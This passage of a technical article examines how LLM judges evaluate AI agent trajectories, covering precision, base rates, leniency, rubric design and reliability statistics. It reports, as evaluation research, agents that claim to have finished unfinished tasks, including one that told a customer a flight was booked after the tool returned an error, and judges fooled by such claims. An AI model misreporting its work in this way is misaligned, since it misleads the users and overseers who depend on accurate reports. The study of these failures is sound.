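| GPT-4o mini, tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 71.7 |
| NNetNav | 52.5% | 82.4% | 64.1 |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the trajectories each one accepted were failures. For the NNetNav judge, the share was nearly half. Its model doesn't explain most of the difference, because Lù and colleagues ran it on Llama 3.3, and the simpler judge on the same model had 67.7% precision with only slightly lower recall. The two judges differ in input, prompt and rating scale, so the comparison can't show which of these lowered the NNetNav judge's precision.

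The checking programs, by contrast, rarely passed failed trajectories but marked 44% of the successful ones as failures. In one WebArena task, the user asks which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. The program accepts only the park's name, so it fails an agent that names Acadia National Park in a full sentence.

The published success rates imply that 295 of the 1,106 trajectories in the test set are good, a base rate of 26.7%. A judge that rejected everything would therefore agree with the experts 73.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0. The NNetNav judge agrees only slightly more often (75.4%), but its kappa is about 0.47. The GPT-4o judge with the tree agrees 85.9% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.66. The checking programs agree with the experts nearly as often (85.4%), with a kappa of about 0.58.

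A judge that recognises success fairly well may do poorly on other questions, so each question needs its own test. The experts found possible side effects in 72 of the test trajectories. The GPT-4o judge caught 66 of these, but only by flagging about 860 of the 1,106 trajectories, so its precision was 7.7%. The best precision on this question was about 14%. The same GPT-4o judge was much better at detecting loops, with 80% precision and 97% recall.

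Lù and colleagues also varied what the GPT-4o mini judge could see of the final page:

| Final page shown as | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot and accessibility tree | 62.1% | 81.7% | 70.6 |
| Accessibility tree only | 61.5% | 86.1% | 71.7 |
| Screenshot only | 64.5% | 78.3% | 70.8 |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 66.7 |

The judge had the best recall with the tree alone and the best precision with the screenshot alone. Lù and colleagues conclude that extra information distracts the judge. The precision figures are too close together to prove this, because each rests on about 400 accepted trajectories and chance alone can easily shift it by two or three points. In the last row, the judge was not given the final page and worked only from the actions and the agent's own account, yet it lost just four or five points of F1. This suggests that the judge relied heavily on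 the agent's account in all four versions, and such reliance is a known cause of over-acceptance.

### The same benchmark in 2026

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. Wan and colleagues tested a newer judge, SeekJudge, on AgentRewardBench. It consists of four agents that share one open model with 9 billion parameters. Two agents turn each step into a few lines of text. A third reads the resulting timeline and, when it needs a detail, picks out a screenshot and sends a question about it to the fourth. The fourth receives only the question and the screenshot. The exchange can last up to eight rounds. The third agent then scores the trajectory from 0 to 100 on seven dimensions, such as how complete the task is and how reliable the evidence of failure is, and a small statistical model combines the seven scores into one.

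Since the final score is continuous, a developer can set the threshold anywhere. Lowering it accepts more good trajectories but also more bad ones. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives an ROC curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen good trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. SeekJudge's area under the curve on AgentRewardBench is 0.935.

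At the threshold that Wan and colleagues chose, precision was 74.2%, recall 79.2% and F1 76.6. Precision can be 74% even with an area under the curve of 0.935 because bad trajectories outnumber good ones here by almost three to one. If the judge accepts just 10% of the bad ones, they make up about a quarter of the accepted set.

The F1 score is barely above the 75.9 that the GPT-4o judge reached in 2025. Wan and colleagues also fitted the statistical model and its threshold partly on AgentRewardBench's own labels. When they scored each trajectory with a version that hadn't been fitted on that trajectory's label, F1 fell to 75.9, matching GPT-4o's. The progress is mostly in lower cost, since a small open model now performs as well as a large commercial one.

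Other recent judges have passed 70% precision by being stricter. WebJudge, running on OpenAI's o4-mini, reached 82.0% precision but accepted only 47.8% of good trajectories (its recall). CUAJudge, running on GPT-5 mini, had 75.2% precision and 53.6% recall.

Stronger models do better, at least on other data. On the 278 difficult trajectories mentioned earlier, Codex with GPT-5.5 had 87.2% precision and 70.3% recall, while the blind human expert had 80.3% precision and 84.1% recall. The comparison probably favors Codex a little, because Wan and colleagues had used the same Codex setup to look for suspicious labels, and people changed 12 labels as a result. Codex cost about a hundred times as much to run as SeekJudge.

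### Step-by-step labels

A single verdict on a long trajectory doesn't show where the judge goes wrong. OSWorld-Pro, the step-by-step study by Wang and colleagues, divides its tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. For every step, people recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether it was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether the step completed the subgoal. The judge received the whole trajectory in one request, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots, and had to answer the same four questions.

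The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common answer. All three models ran at their highest reasoning setting.

| | Which subgoal | Feasible | Progress | Completed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 | 95.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | 82.0 |
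| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.6 | 62.0 | 69.2 | 94.8 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 | 75.7 |

The models have trouble with impossible subgoals and are poor at telling whether a step helped. Wang and colleagues suspect that these two questions are more subjective. For example, an option can look unavailable until someone opens the right submenu. But independent annotators agreed only slightly less on them, with a kappa of 0.85 for feasibility and 0.87 for progress, compared with 0.94 for completion and 0.99 for the choice of subgoal. Ambiguity that lowers human agreement by a few points can't explain why the best model loses 30 points on feasibility.

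More reasoning made this error worse. People marked subgoals as infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 9.7% with reasoning off and 5.1% at the highest setting. Between those settings, its feasibility score fell from 67.5 to 61.9 but its completion score rose from 67.8 to 94.3, so a developer who tested only completion would conclude that more reasoning is always better.

### Why some benchmarks report kappas near 0.9

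Some studies find much closer agreement between judges and people than AgentRewardBench did, partly because the models are newer. The judges' task is also easier, because they check an attempt against specific criteria or a known answer instead of deciding whether it succeeded overall.

*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 842 professional tasks based on "skills", which are written instructions for a certain kind of work. Two experts edited each task's checklist until every item tested one thing and had a clear condition for passing. The judge, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, decides each item separately. On 941 of these decisions from 50 tasks, two runs of the judge disagreed with people 3.6% and 3.4% of the time, with kappas of 0.90 and 0.91.

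In *LiveMCP-101*, Yin, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave the judge a reference answer instead. Their 101 tasks involve live data, such as the five newest open issues in a software project, so stored answers go out of date. To get a current reference answer, they wrote a plan for each task and had a second agent follow it while the agent under test worked on the same task. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared the two outputs and rated the tested agent's result and trajectory from 1 to 5. In a blind study of 30 tasks and six agents, kappa between the judge and experts was above 0.85 for results and above 0.78 for trajectories.

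These last figures use a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. This makes sense for ratings, but it penalizes one-point disagreements only lightly. LiveMCP-101 counts only results rated 5 as successes, so a judge that often gave a 5 where experts gave a 4 would inflate the success rate while lowering the weighted kappa only slightly.

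Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, describe a simple way to turn an existing benchmark into this kind of test. They rewrite its requirements as "grading notes", short statements such as "Agent should enable Wifi". The judge reads the trajectory and decides whether the agent satisfied each note, one at a time. It judges each note several times, and the majority verdict counts. The agent's progress is the share of notes it satisfies.

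For the battery purchase, the notes might require that the batteries be rechargeable, that the pack hold four and that the shop sell no cheaper pack of that kind. The first note points the judge to a detail it would probably miss otherwise. But someone has to write the notes, and a high kappa only means that the judge applies them as people would. If the writer forgets to mention the price, the judge and the experts will both accept an overpriced purchase. References also take work, and Yin and colleagues spent about 120 expert hours revising their plans.

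High agreement on single items also doesn't guarantee an accurate pass rate. Under SkillForgeBench's strict scoring, an attempt passes only if it satisfies every checklist item, so one wrongly failed item fails the whole attempt. If a judge wrongly fails 4% of items, independently of one another, a perfect attempt at a task with eight items passes only 0.96⁸ ≈ 72% of the time.

Li and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge of the same 50 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. The average share of completed items fell only from 82.2% to 78.0%, but the share of tasks with every item completed fell from 52% to 30%. Human judges put the latter share at 54%. Both model judges ranked the study's three agents in the same order, so the choice of judge affected the absolute scores much more than the ranking.

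### From one base rate to another

Precision changes with the base rate, so predicting it for a new agent requires the judge's recall and false-positive rate. Studies often omit the false-positive rate, but readers can calculate it from the precision, recall and base rate.

Take the NNetNav judge on the 1,106 test trajectories of AgentRewardBench, of which 295 are good and 811 bad:

1. A recall of 82.4% means that it accepted 243 of the 295 good ones.
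2. These 243 are 52.5% of everything it accepted, so it accepted 463 trajectories in total.
3. The remaining 220 were bad, so its false-positive rate is 220 / 811, or about 27%.

The same steps give the GPT-4o judge a false-positive rate of 13%, about half that of the NNetNav judge. With these rates, the precision formula from the first section gives the following values at other base rates:

| Base rate | Precision of the NNetNav judge | Precision of the GPT-4o judge |
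|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 25% |
| 10% | 25% | 41% |
| 26.7% (AgentRewardBench) | 52.5% | 69.8% |
| 60% | 82% | 90% |

Even the weakest judge in the study produces a fairly clean set of trajectories when the agent succeeds 60% of the time, but when the agent succeeds 10% of the time, most of the trajectories the best judge accepts are bad.

The calculation assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same when the tasks change. They often don't. Here are the GPT-4o judge's results on each part of AgentRewardBench, with base rates and false-positive rates worked out from the published figures:

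| Benchmark | Trajectories | Base rate | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 108 | 7% | 77.8% | 87.5% | 2% |
| WorkArena++ | 348 | 15% | 63.0% | 55.8% | 6% |
| VisualWebArena | 276 | 29% | 63.0% | 86.1% | 20% |
| WebArena | 310 | 38% | 70.2% | 89.1% | 24% |
| WorkArena | 64 | 58% | 94.6% | 94.6% | 7% |

The judge has the same precision on WorkArena++ and VisualWebArena, but for different reasons. On VisualWebArena it wrongly accepts one failure in five. On WorkArena++ it wrongly accepts only one in 17, but good trajectories are rare and it misses almost half of them. A stricter prompt might help on VisualWebArena but would probably make the results on WorkArena++ worse. Some rows are based on very few trajectories, and AssistantBench has only eight good ones.

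### Correcting a reported success rate

The same two error rates can correct a success rate that comes from a judge. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and true success rate *b*, the share of trajectories that the judge accepts, *q*, is made up of accepted good ones and accepted bad ones:

*q* = *r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)

Solving for *b* gives:

*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

The NNetNav judge accepted 463 of 1,106 trajectories, or 41.9%. Its recall was 82.4% and its false-positive rate was 27.1%, so the formula gives 14.8 / 55.3, or 26.7%, which matches the experts' figure. This match only shows that the algebra works, because the error rates came from the same trajectories. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

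The correction assumes that the experts' labels are right and that the judge accepts good trajectories more often than bad ones. A wide gap is preferable, because dividing by *r* − *f* magnifies every error. For the NNetNav judge, one point of error in the judged rate becomes 1.8 points in the corrected rate. The estimates of *r* and *f* also have sampling errors, and with a small validation set the corrected rate can fall below zero.

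The most demanding assumption is that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the new agent as on the agents in the validation set. AgentRewardBench lets us check this. The last column below shows the GPT-4o judge's figure for each agent, corrected using the judge's recall and false-positive rate over all four agents together.

| Agent | Experts | Checking programs | GPT-4o judge | Judge, corrected |
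|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 20.4% | 38.0% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 16.3% | 35.3% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 19.5% | 31.7% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0% | 13.3% | 17.5% | 6.3% |

The correction helps for three agents but is badly wrong for the fourth, Llama 3.3. The judge's original figure for this agent was almost exactly right, and the formula reduced it to a third of the true rate. One reason is that Llama 3.3 can't read images and so did none of the VisualWebArena tasks, where the judge is especially lenient. Leaving those tasks out of the error rates raises the corrected figure only to about 9.5%, so the judge must also have made different mistakes on this agent's attempts at the other tasks.

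Even uncorrected, the judge ranked the four agents in the same order as the experts, while the checking programs put Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o. The judge's raw success rates may therefore be good enough for comparing agents. To report an absolute success rate for a new agent, it is safer to have experts label a random sample of that agent's trajectories and estimate the judge's error rates from those labels.

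## Systematic errors and what reduces them

Some of a judge's errors are random and partly cancel out over many trajectories. Others consistently push ratings in the same direction, so collecting more ratings doesn't remove them. The best-documented of these systematic errors is leniency. Many judges accept failed attempts far more often than they reject successful ones.

### Accepting failed attempts

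Andrade and colleagues call this agreement bias. They tested models from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta as judges of about 1,300 trajectories from two benchmarks, VisualWebArena and OSWorld. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 47% of the VisualWebArena tasks, and UI-TARS-1.5, a model trained to operate computers, completed 22% of the OSWorld tasks. The judges saw the screenshots and actions and labelled each trajectory a success, a partial success or a failure. Partial successes counted as failures. The ground truth came from the benchmarks' checking programs. Andrade and colleagues first repaired the faulty programs in VisualWebArena, which raised that benchmark's agreement with human labels from 85% to 98%.

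Every model was lenient. GPT-4.1 mini accepted 60% of the failed trajectories, Gemini 2.5 Flash 45%, and GPT-5, the most accurate judge in the study, 22%. Recall does not measure this leniency, because a judge that accepts nearly everything will always have high recall. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, recognized 96% of the successes, ten percentage points more than GPT-5.

The usual ways of getting better answers from a model helped surprisingly little. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on VisualWebArena:

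| Method | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 91% | 56% |
| Written reasoning | 90% | 53% |
| Written reasoning, but only "success" or "failure" allowed | 90% | 64% |
| Written reasoning, majority of eight verdicts | 92% | 52% |
| Prompt adapted from Pan and colleagues | 83% | 47% |
| Extended thinking | 90% | 45% |

Written reasoning doesn't help much because the judge often produces a plausible justification for whatever the agent did. Majority voting works only if the judge is right more often than it is wrong. On failed trajectories, a single sampled verdict was right 48% of the time, so voting mostly repeats the error.

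Without a "partial success" option (third row), the judge accepted 64% of failures instead of 53%, presumably because it had no intermediate rating for attempts that got most of the way. Scales with more than three levels brought no further improvement. The judge may also not use the full range of a longer scale. When the same model rated its confidence in the agent's work from 1 to 10, 74% of the ratings fell in the top tenth of the range. A higher threshold can't separate good trajectories from bad ones if both have the top rating.

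### Describing success before seeing the attempt

The remedy that Andrade and colleagues propose splits the judging into two requests:

1. The model receives the task and a screenshot of the starting page, but nothing the agent did. It describes how people usually accomplish tasks of this kind.
2. The judge receives this description together with the whole trajectory, reasons about it and gives a label.

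For the battery task, the description might include sorting by price, checking that the product is rechargeable, checking the pack size and completing the checkout. When the judge then reaches the product page with "alkaline" in its title, it can compare that title with the already written requirement that the product be rechargeable.

The method lowered the false-positive rate of every model tested. The figures below are averages of the two benchmarks.

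| Judge | Recall, one step | Recall, two steps | False-positive rate, one step | False-positive rate, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 92% | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 89% | 56% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 88% | 45% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 87% | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 85% | 22% | 13% |

The description and the verdict have to be requested separately. When a single prompt asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for both, its false-positive rate on VisualWebArena only fell from 53% to 51%. Splitting the same prompt into two requests lowered the rate to 33%, and using a special prompt for the description lowered it to 29%. Andrade and colleagues think that a model that can already see the trajectory tends to write a description that fits it. The quality of the description seems less important, since one written by a weaker model worked almost as well. Giving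 the judge a web search tool instead of a description didn't help.

The main drawback is that recall fell by up to six points. Part of that drop occurs because the two-step judge and the checking program use different criteria for success. Suppose the user wants the cheapest product of some kind and the agent buys the first search result without comparing prices. If that product happens to be the cheapest, the checking program accepts the attempt, but the judge rejects it. The rejection is an error when the goal is to report a success rate, but it may be the better verdict for choosing examples to learn from, since the first result won't always be the cheapest.

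The extra request also uses more tokens. Andrade and colleagues measured this with a judge that checks the agent's work whenever the agent reports that it has finished, and either accepts the result or sends the agent back to work with written feedback. On VisualWebArena, the agent alone completed 45% of the tasks. An ordinary judge raised this to 46% with 1.5 times as many tokens, and the two-step judge raised it to 54% with 2.2 times as many.

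In that experiment, the two-step judge wrongly rejected finished work on 7.4% of the tasks, but the agent went on to fail only 0.8%. In the early experiments by Pan and colleagues, by contrast, a second try after a wrong rejection nearly always failed. One likely reason for the difference is that the agent here could continue from where it was, with feedback about what to check, instead of starting over.

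The method doesn't help when the judge misreads the screen. In one VisualWebArena task, the agent and the judge both miscounted the objects in a picture, and the judge accepted the wrong answer.

### Unfinished tasks that look finished

Newer models are less lenient, but the problem remains. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 trajectories from websites, Android phones, Ubuntu and Windows. The agents ran on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models and succeeded 43% of the time. Three people labelled each trajectory independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges received the agent's reasoning and actions as text, along with the last five screenshots.

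Sun and colleagues also made a hard subset of 284 trajectories, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. About 70% of these are failures. Here are six of the judges:

| Judge | Recall, all | False-positive rate, all | Recall, hard | False-positive rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 11% | 70% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 12% | 66% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 13% | 48% | 35% |
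| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 18% | 81% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 31% | 91% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100% | 54% | 99% | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was right 89.7% of the time on the full set. On the hard subset, its accuracy dropped to 69.7%, no better than rejecting everything, and the average judge's accuracy was 52%.

Accuracy makes the best judges look worse than they are, though. Claude Opus 4.8 still recognized 70% of the successes and 70% of the failures. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two rates, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 70%, GPT-4o 54% and Qwen3-VL-30B 50%, so only the weaker judges were close to chance on these hard cases. People also found these trajectories difficult, so a judge should do better on an ordinary sample.

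In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an unfinished task. This mistake made up at least 48% of every judge's errors. Many of the hard failures end with the agent claiming to have finished.

### Relying on the agent's text

Sun and colleagues varied the judges' input to find out what the verdicts depend on. Choosing different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point and reversed 5% to 7% of verdicts, about as many as running the same judge twice with some randomness did. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and reversed 22.7% of verdicts. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and reversed 11.6%.

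Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely on the agent's own narrative, and that this is why a confident closing claim fools them. That may well be right, but the experiment doesn't quite establish it. A judge given five screenshots of a 50-step trajectory knows about the other 45 steps only from the text, so removing the text would hurt even a perfect judge. Most of the lost accuracy also came from removing the actions, which are a record of what the agent did, not part of its narrative. Andrade and colleagues left the agent's reasoning out of the judge's input, yet their judges were still very lenient. Changing only the closing claim would be a more direct test.

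Whatever the cause, a judge's prompt can tell it which evidence to trust. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, study which of two conflicting values an agent's behaviour favours, such as care and authority. Their judge has to rank evidence in this order:

1. What changed in the environment, and what the tools returned.
2. Which tools the agent called, with which arguments and in which order.
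3. What the agent wrote in its reasoning.

The judge must also name the steps that support each score. In the battery task, these rules would give the product page more weight than the agent's claim that rechargeable batteries are on their way. But a judge that gets only the last five screenshots of a long trajectory may have to rely on the agent's account of earlier steps, so the screenshots should include the steps where the agent had to meet the user's requirements.

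### Training a judge to reject failures

Sun and colleagues also trained two judges, called OS-Shepherd, from open Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion and 35 billion parameters. Labelling the benchmark's 1,019 trajectories by hand had taken about 800 hours, which was too slow to produce enough training data, so they had several strong judges rate a much larger collection and kept only the trajectories on which the judges nearly all agreed. They fine-tuned the models on about 97,000 of these judgments, including the written reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on failures that look like successes.

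The smaller judge changed as follows:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, all trajectories | 99% | 87% |
| False-positive rate, all trajectories | 40% | 14% |
| Balanced accuracy, all trajectories | 79% | 86% |
| Recall, hard subset | 98% | 66% |
| False-positive rate, hard subset | 86% | 42% |
| Balanced accuracy, hard subset | 56% | 62% |

On the full set, this is a large improvement. On the hard subset, the judge mostly replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections. It rejects many more failures, but also a third of the successes. After training, the larger model did about as well as the smaller one, and slightly better on the hard subset.

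The practical benefit is the lower price. Judging the full set once costs $1.36 with the smaller OS-Shepherd, about $45 with GPT-5.5 and about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8. The stricter behaviour also carried over to three older benchmarks that Sun and colleagues had kept out of the training data. Much of the change there was also a shift towards rejection, and balanced accuracy changed little.

Keeping only the trajectories on which strong judges agree removes disputed cases, but a failure that they all label a success will enter the training data with that label. This is a concern because the judges tend to be wrong about the same trajectories. A majority vote of the best three was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone.

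### Learning a rubric from known outcomes

Training changes the model, but a developer can also leave the model alone and improve the rubric. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, automate this with a method called RubricForge:

1. The judge rates a few trajectories with a generic rubric, and a program compares its verdicts with the known outcomes.
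2. A model reads the trajectories that the judge got wrong, along with their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric. It has to describe evidence that is visible in a trajectory, since the judge won't know the outcome later.
3. The judge tries the new rubric on a separate validation set.
4. After many rounds, the rubric with the best validation result becomes the final one.

Quinn and colleagues tested this on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests for a shop or an airline and a program checks the final state of the database. They used 85 trajectories for learning, 26 for validation and 62 for testing. Qwen2.5-7B served as both agent and judge.

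The learned rubric has five criteria, which require the agent to verify the customer's identity, look up the order successfully, carry out the request with the customer's confirmation, call tools without errors and communicate clearly. These criteria are more specific than a general instruction to check for success, and anyone can read and edit them. Some may be too strict. For example, the rubric treats repeated look-ups as a sign of failure, although an agent might mistype an order number and then correct it.

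With the learned rubric, the judge accepted 6 of the 52 failed trajectories, compared with 9 under the generic rubric. This is a reduction of one third, although the paper describes it as about half as many. In one of the three failures that the judge caught only with the learned rubric, the booking tool had returned an error about the payment amount, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked.

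The judge agreed with the true outcomes 77% of the time with the learned rubric and 73% with the generic one, but the difference is not statistically significant. The two rubrics gave different verdicts on only three trajectories, so the evidence is equally weak for this gain and for the reduction in wrong acceptances, which Quinn and colleagues argue matters more than overall agreement.

The judge was also very weak. With either rubric, it accepted only 2 of the 10 successful trajectories, and a judge that rejected every trajectory would have agreed with the outcomes 84% of the time. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the learned rubric reduced wrong acceptances only from 23 to 22 out of 47. A test with a stronger judge and more trajectories would be much more informative.

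Quinn and colleagues also tried a simpler alternative, keeping the generic rubric and adding four labelled trajectories as examples. This raised wrong acceptances on τ-bench from 9 to 17. Adding examples to a prompt is common, so it is worth checking that they don't make the judge more lenient.

### Too much credit for partly good work

Leniency also affects ratings of how well an agent did something. Sun and colleagues had annotators rate how closely the agent's actions matched what the user wanted in the 440 trajectories that people had marked as successes. The annotators gave each trajectory either 0.5 or 1. Judges gave the top rating almost regardless of what the agent had done. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate judge, with an average accuracy of 58.7% across the two levels, compared with 50% for giving every trajectory a 1.

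On a scale of 1 to 5 with a threshold of 4, the same habit would turn a 3 into a 4 and let the attempt pass. Defining the middle rating clearly is one remedy, as it is for NNetNav's vague rubric. Dong and colleagues do this in Agent-ValueBench, where the judge scores each rubric item 0 for no support, 1 for partial support or 2 for clear support. Each item has its own description of the behaviour that earns each score, and psychologists checked the rubrics by hand.

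A similar item for the battery task could be whether the agent made sure the batteries were rechargeable. An agent would score 2 if it confirmed this on the product page, 1 if it searched for rechargeable batteries but never checked the product, and 0 if it ignored the requirement. The agent in the example would get a 1.

### Wrong arguments and invented tool calls

A trajectory can look fine overall but contain a small, serious mistake. For example, the agent may call a tool that doesn't exist, or call the right tool with the wrong date. Measuring whether a judge notices such mistakes requires trajectories where they are already known, and real examples are slow to find.

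*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes making test pairs by damaging correct trajectories. A program makes one change to a copy of a correct trajectory, such as altering an argument, replacing a tool's name with another, inserting a call to a made-up tool, removing a step or cutting the trajectory off halfway. The judge then compares the original with the damaged copy twice, once in each order. Nobody has to label the pairs, because the original is better by construction. The share of pairs in which the judge prefers the original shows how well it detects each kind of damage.

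KC has tested judges this way only on written answers, so BabelJudge provides a method for testing trajectory judges but no evidence yet about them. A threshold requires absolute ratings, so anyone who uses one should have the judge rate each version separately and check that the damaged version scores below the threshold.

Artificial damage also differs from real mistakes. If a program changes the city in a weather request from Paris to Lyon but leaves the result for Paris, the judge can spot the mismatch. If an agent asked about the wrong city itself, the result would match the request, and the judge could find the mistake only by comparing the request with what the user asked for. A test with damaged trajectories could therefore make a judge look better than it is. Some damage may also be harmless, such as an extra argument that the tool ignores, and a judge of outcomes would be right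 to accept it.

*AgentHallu* (2026) instead collects mistakes from real runs of seven agents and sorts the tool mistakes into missing calls, incorrect arguments and unnecessary calls. It excludes every trajectory on which four model judges agreed. This makes the test demanding, so a judge's score on it will understate how well the judge does on ordinary trajectories.

The most direct evidence on trajectories is the customer-support simulation described earlier, in which a judge that checked every step found all 200 hidden faults. Mohammadi asks this judge to say whether each step was appropriate, give the number of the first step that went wrong and choose a type of fault from a list. The list includes calling a tool that doesn't serve the agent's current aim and using an argument that appears nowhere in the request or in earlier results. Mohammadi also tells the judge to count a right answer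 reached in the wrong way as a failure. A developer can easily copy these instructions.

### Length

Studies of written answers have found that judges tend to prefer longer ones even when the extra text adds nothing. The evidence on whether they also prefer longer trajectories is mixed.

Andrade and colleagues grouped their trajectories by number of steps and averaged the results of three judges:

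| Benchmark | Steps | Share that succeeded | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 1–5 | 57% | 60% |
| VisualWebArena | 6–19 | 36% | 54% |
| VisualWebArena | 20 or more | 17% | 35% |
| OSWorld | 1–10 | 54% | 59% |
| OSWorld | 11–20 | 20% | 51% |
| OSWorld | 21–30 | 16% | 37% |
| OSWorld | more than 30 | 2% | 11% |

Judges were most lenient with short trajectories, which doesn't mean that they are biased against long ones. Most of the long trajectories came from agents that had lost their way, for example by opening one irrelevant program after another, and such failures are easy to recognize. In the τ-bench test by Quinn and colleagues, the judge likewise accepted none of the 17 failures among the longest third of trajectories.

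Sun and colleagues found the opposite when they ran their judges on older benchmarks, where wrong acceptances on desktop tasks were concentrated in long trajectories. The agents and tasks differ between the studies, and a long trajectory can come from a capable agent that needs 60 steps for a difficult job or from a weak agent repeating the same actions.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of length. BabelJudge includes a suitable test, in which a program pads a correct trajectory with repeated steps and checks whether the judge prefers the padded version. Until someone reports results from such a test, it makes sense to measure the false-positive rate separately for short and long trajectories.

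### Favouring the same model family

Models that judge written answers can recognize and favour their own text. Much less is known about trajectories. Andrade and colleagues provide some evidence from VisualWebArena, where they combined two judges with three agents:

| Judge | Agent | Agent's success rate | Judge's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 53% |
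| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | 31% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | 31% | 58% |

When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o agents, which are about equally good, it accepted 37% of the failures from each. This is the fairest comparison, and it shows no sign that the judge favours its own family. The judge accepted 53% of its own failures, but the Gemini 2.5 agent is also the strongest of the three, and a strong agent's failures tend to look more like successes.

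That result may not apply to judges that read what the agent wrote. Andrade and colleagues gave their judges only screenshots and actions, so the judges had few traces of a model's style to recognize.

Using a judge from a different company than the agent's doesn't eliminate leniency. Qwen3-235B accepted 53% of the Gemini 2.5 agent's failures, the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-4.1 mini accepted 69%. To test whether a judge favours its own family, a developer could have judges from several families rate the same failed trajectories from several agents. If each judge is more lenient with its own family's failures than the other judges are, the agents' strength can't explain the difference, because all the judges rated the same failures.

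## Whether the same trajectory gets the same score again

Leniency raises a judge's ratings, but its ratings of the same trajectory also vary up and down between runs. A judge might give the battery purchase a 3 in one run and a 4 in the next, so with a threshold of 4, the same attempt would first fail and then pass.

Reliability involves three separate questions: whether one judge repeats its own ratings, whether different judges agree, and whether averages over many trajectories agree even when single ratings don't. The answers can be quite different for the same judge.

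### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Tests of repeatability often produce five or ten ratings per trajectory, and many studies summarize these with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For numerical ratings, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same trajectory. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings drawn at random from the whole set, regardless of trajectory. Alpha is 1 if repeated ratings always match, and about 0 if two ratings of the same trajectory differ as much as ratings of different ones.

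Suppose a judge rates two sets of five trajectories twice:

| Trajectory | Mixed set, run 1 | Mixed set, run 2 | Bunched set, run 1 | Bunched set, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

In each set, the judge gives the same score both times on three trajectories and is one point off on two, so the observed disagreement is 2/5 = 0.4. In the mixed set, the expected disagreement is 4.53, and alpha is 1 − 0.4/4.53 = 0.91. The bunched set contains only 4s and 5s, so two ratings picked at random differ little. The expected disagreement is 0.53, and alpha is 0.25.

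Alpha therefore measures how well the ratings distinguish trajectories, and it can be low even when raw agreement is high. For example, *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that people judging chatbot answers agreed 82.7% of the time but had an alpha of only 0.478. The paper treats 0.8 as the accepted minimum, while other studies use 0.667.

With a threshold of 4, no verdict in either set changes between the two runs. Alpha on the ratings doesn't show how many verdicts change, so a developer who only needs to accept or reject trajectories should also count the changes.

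### One judge, several runs

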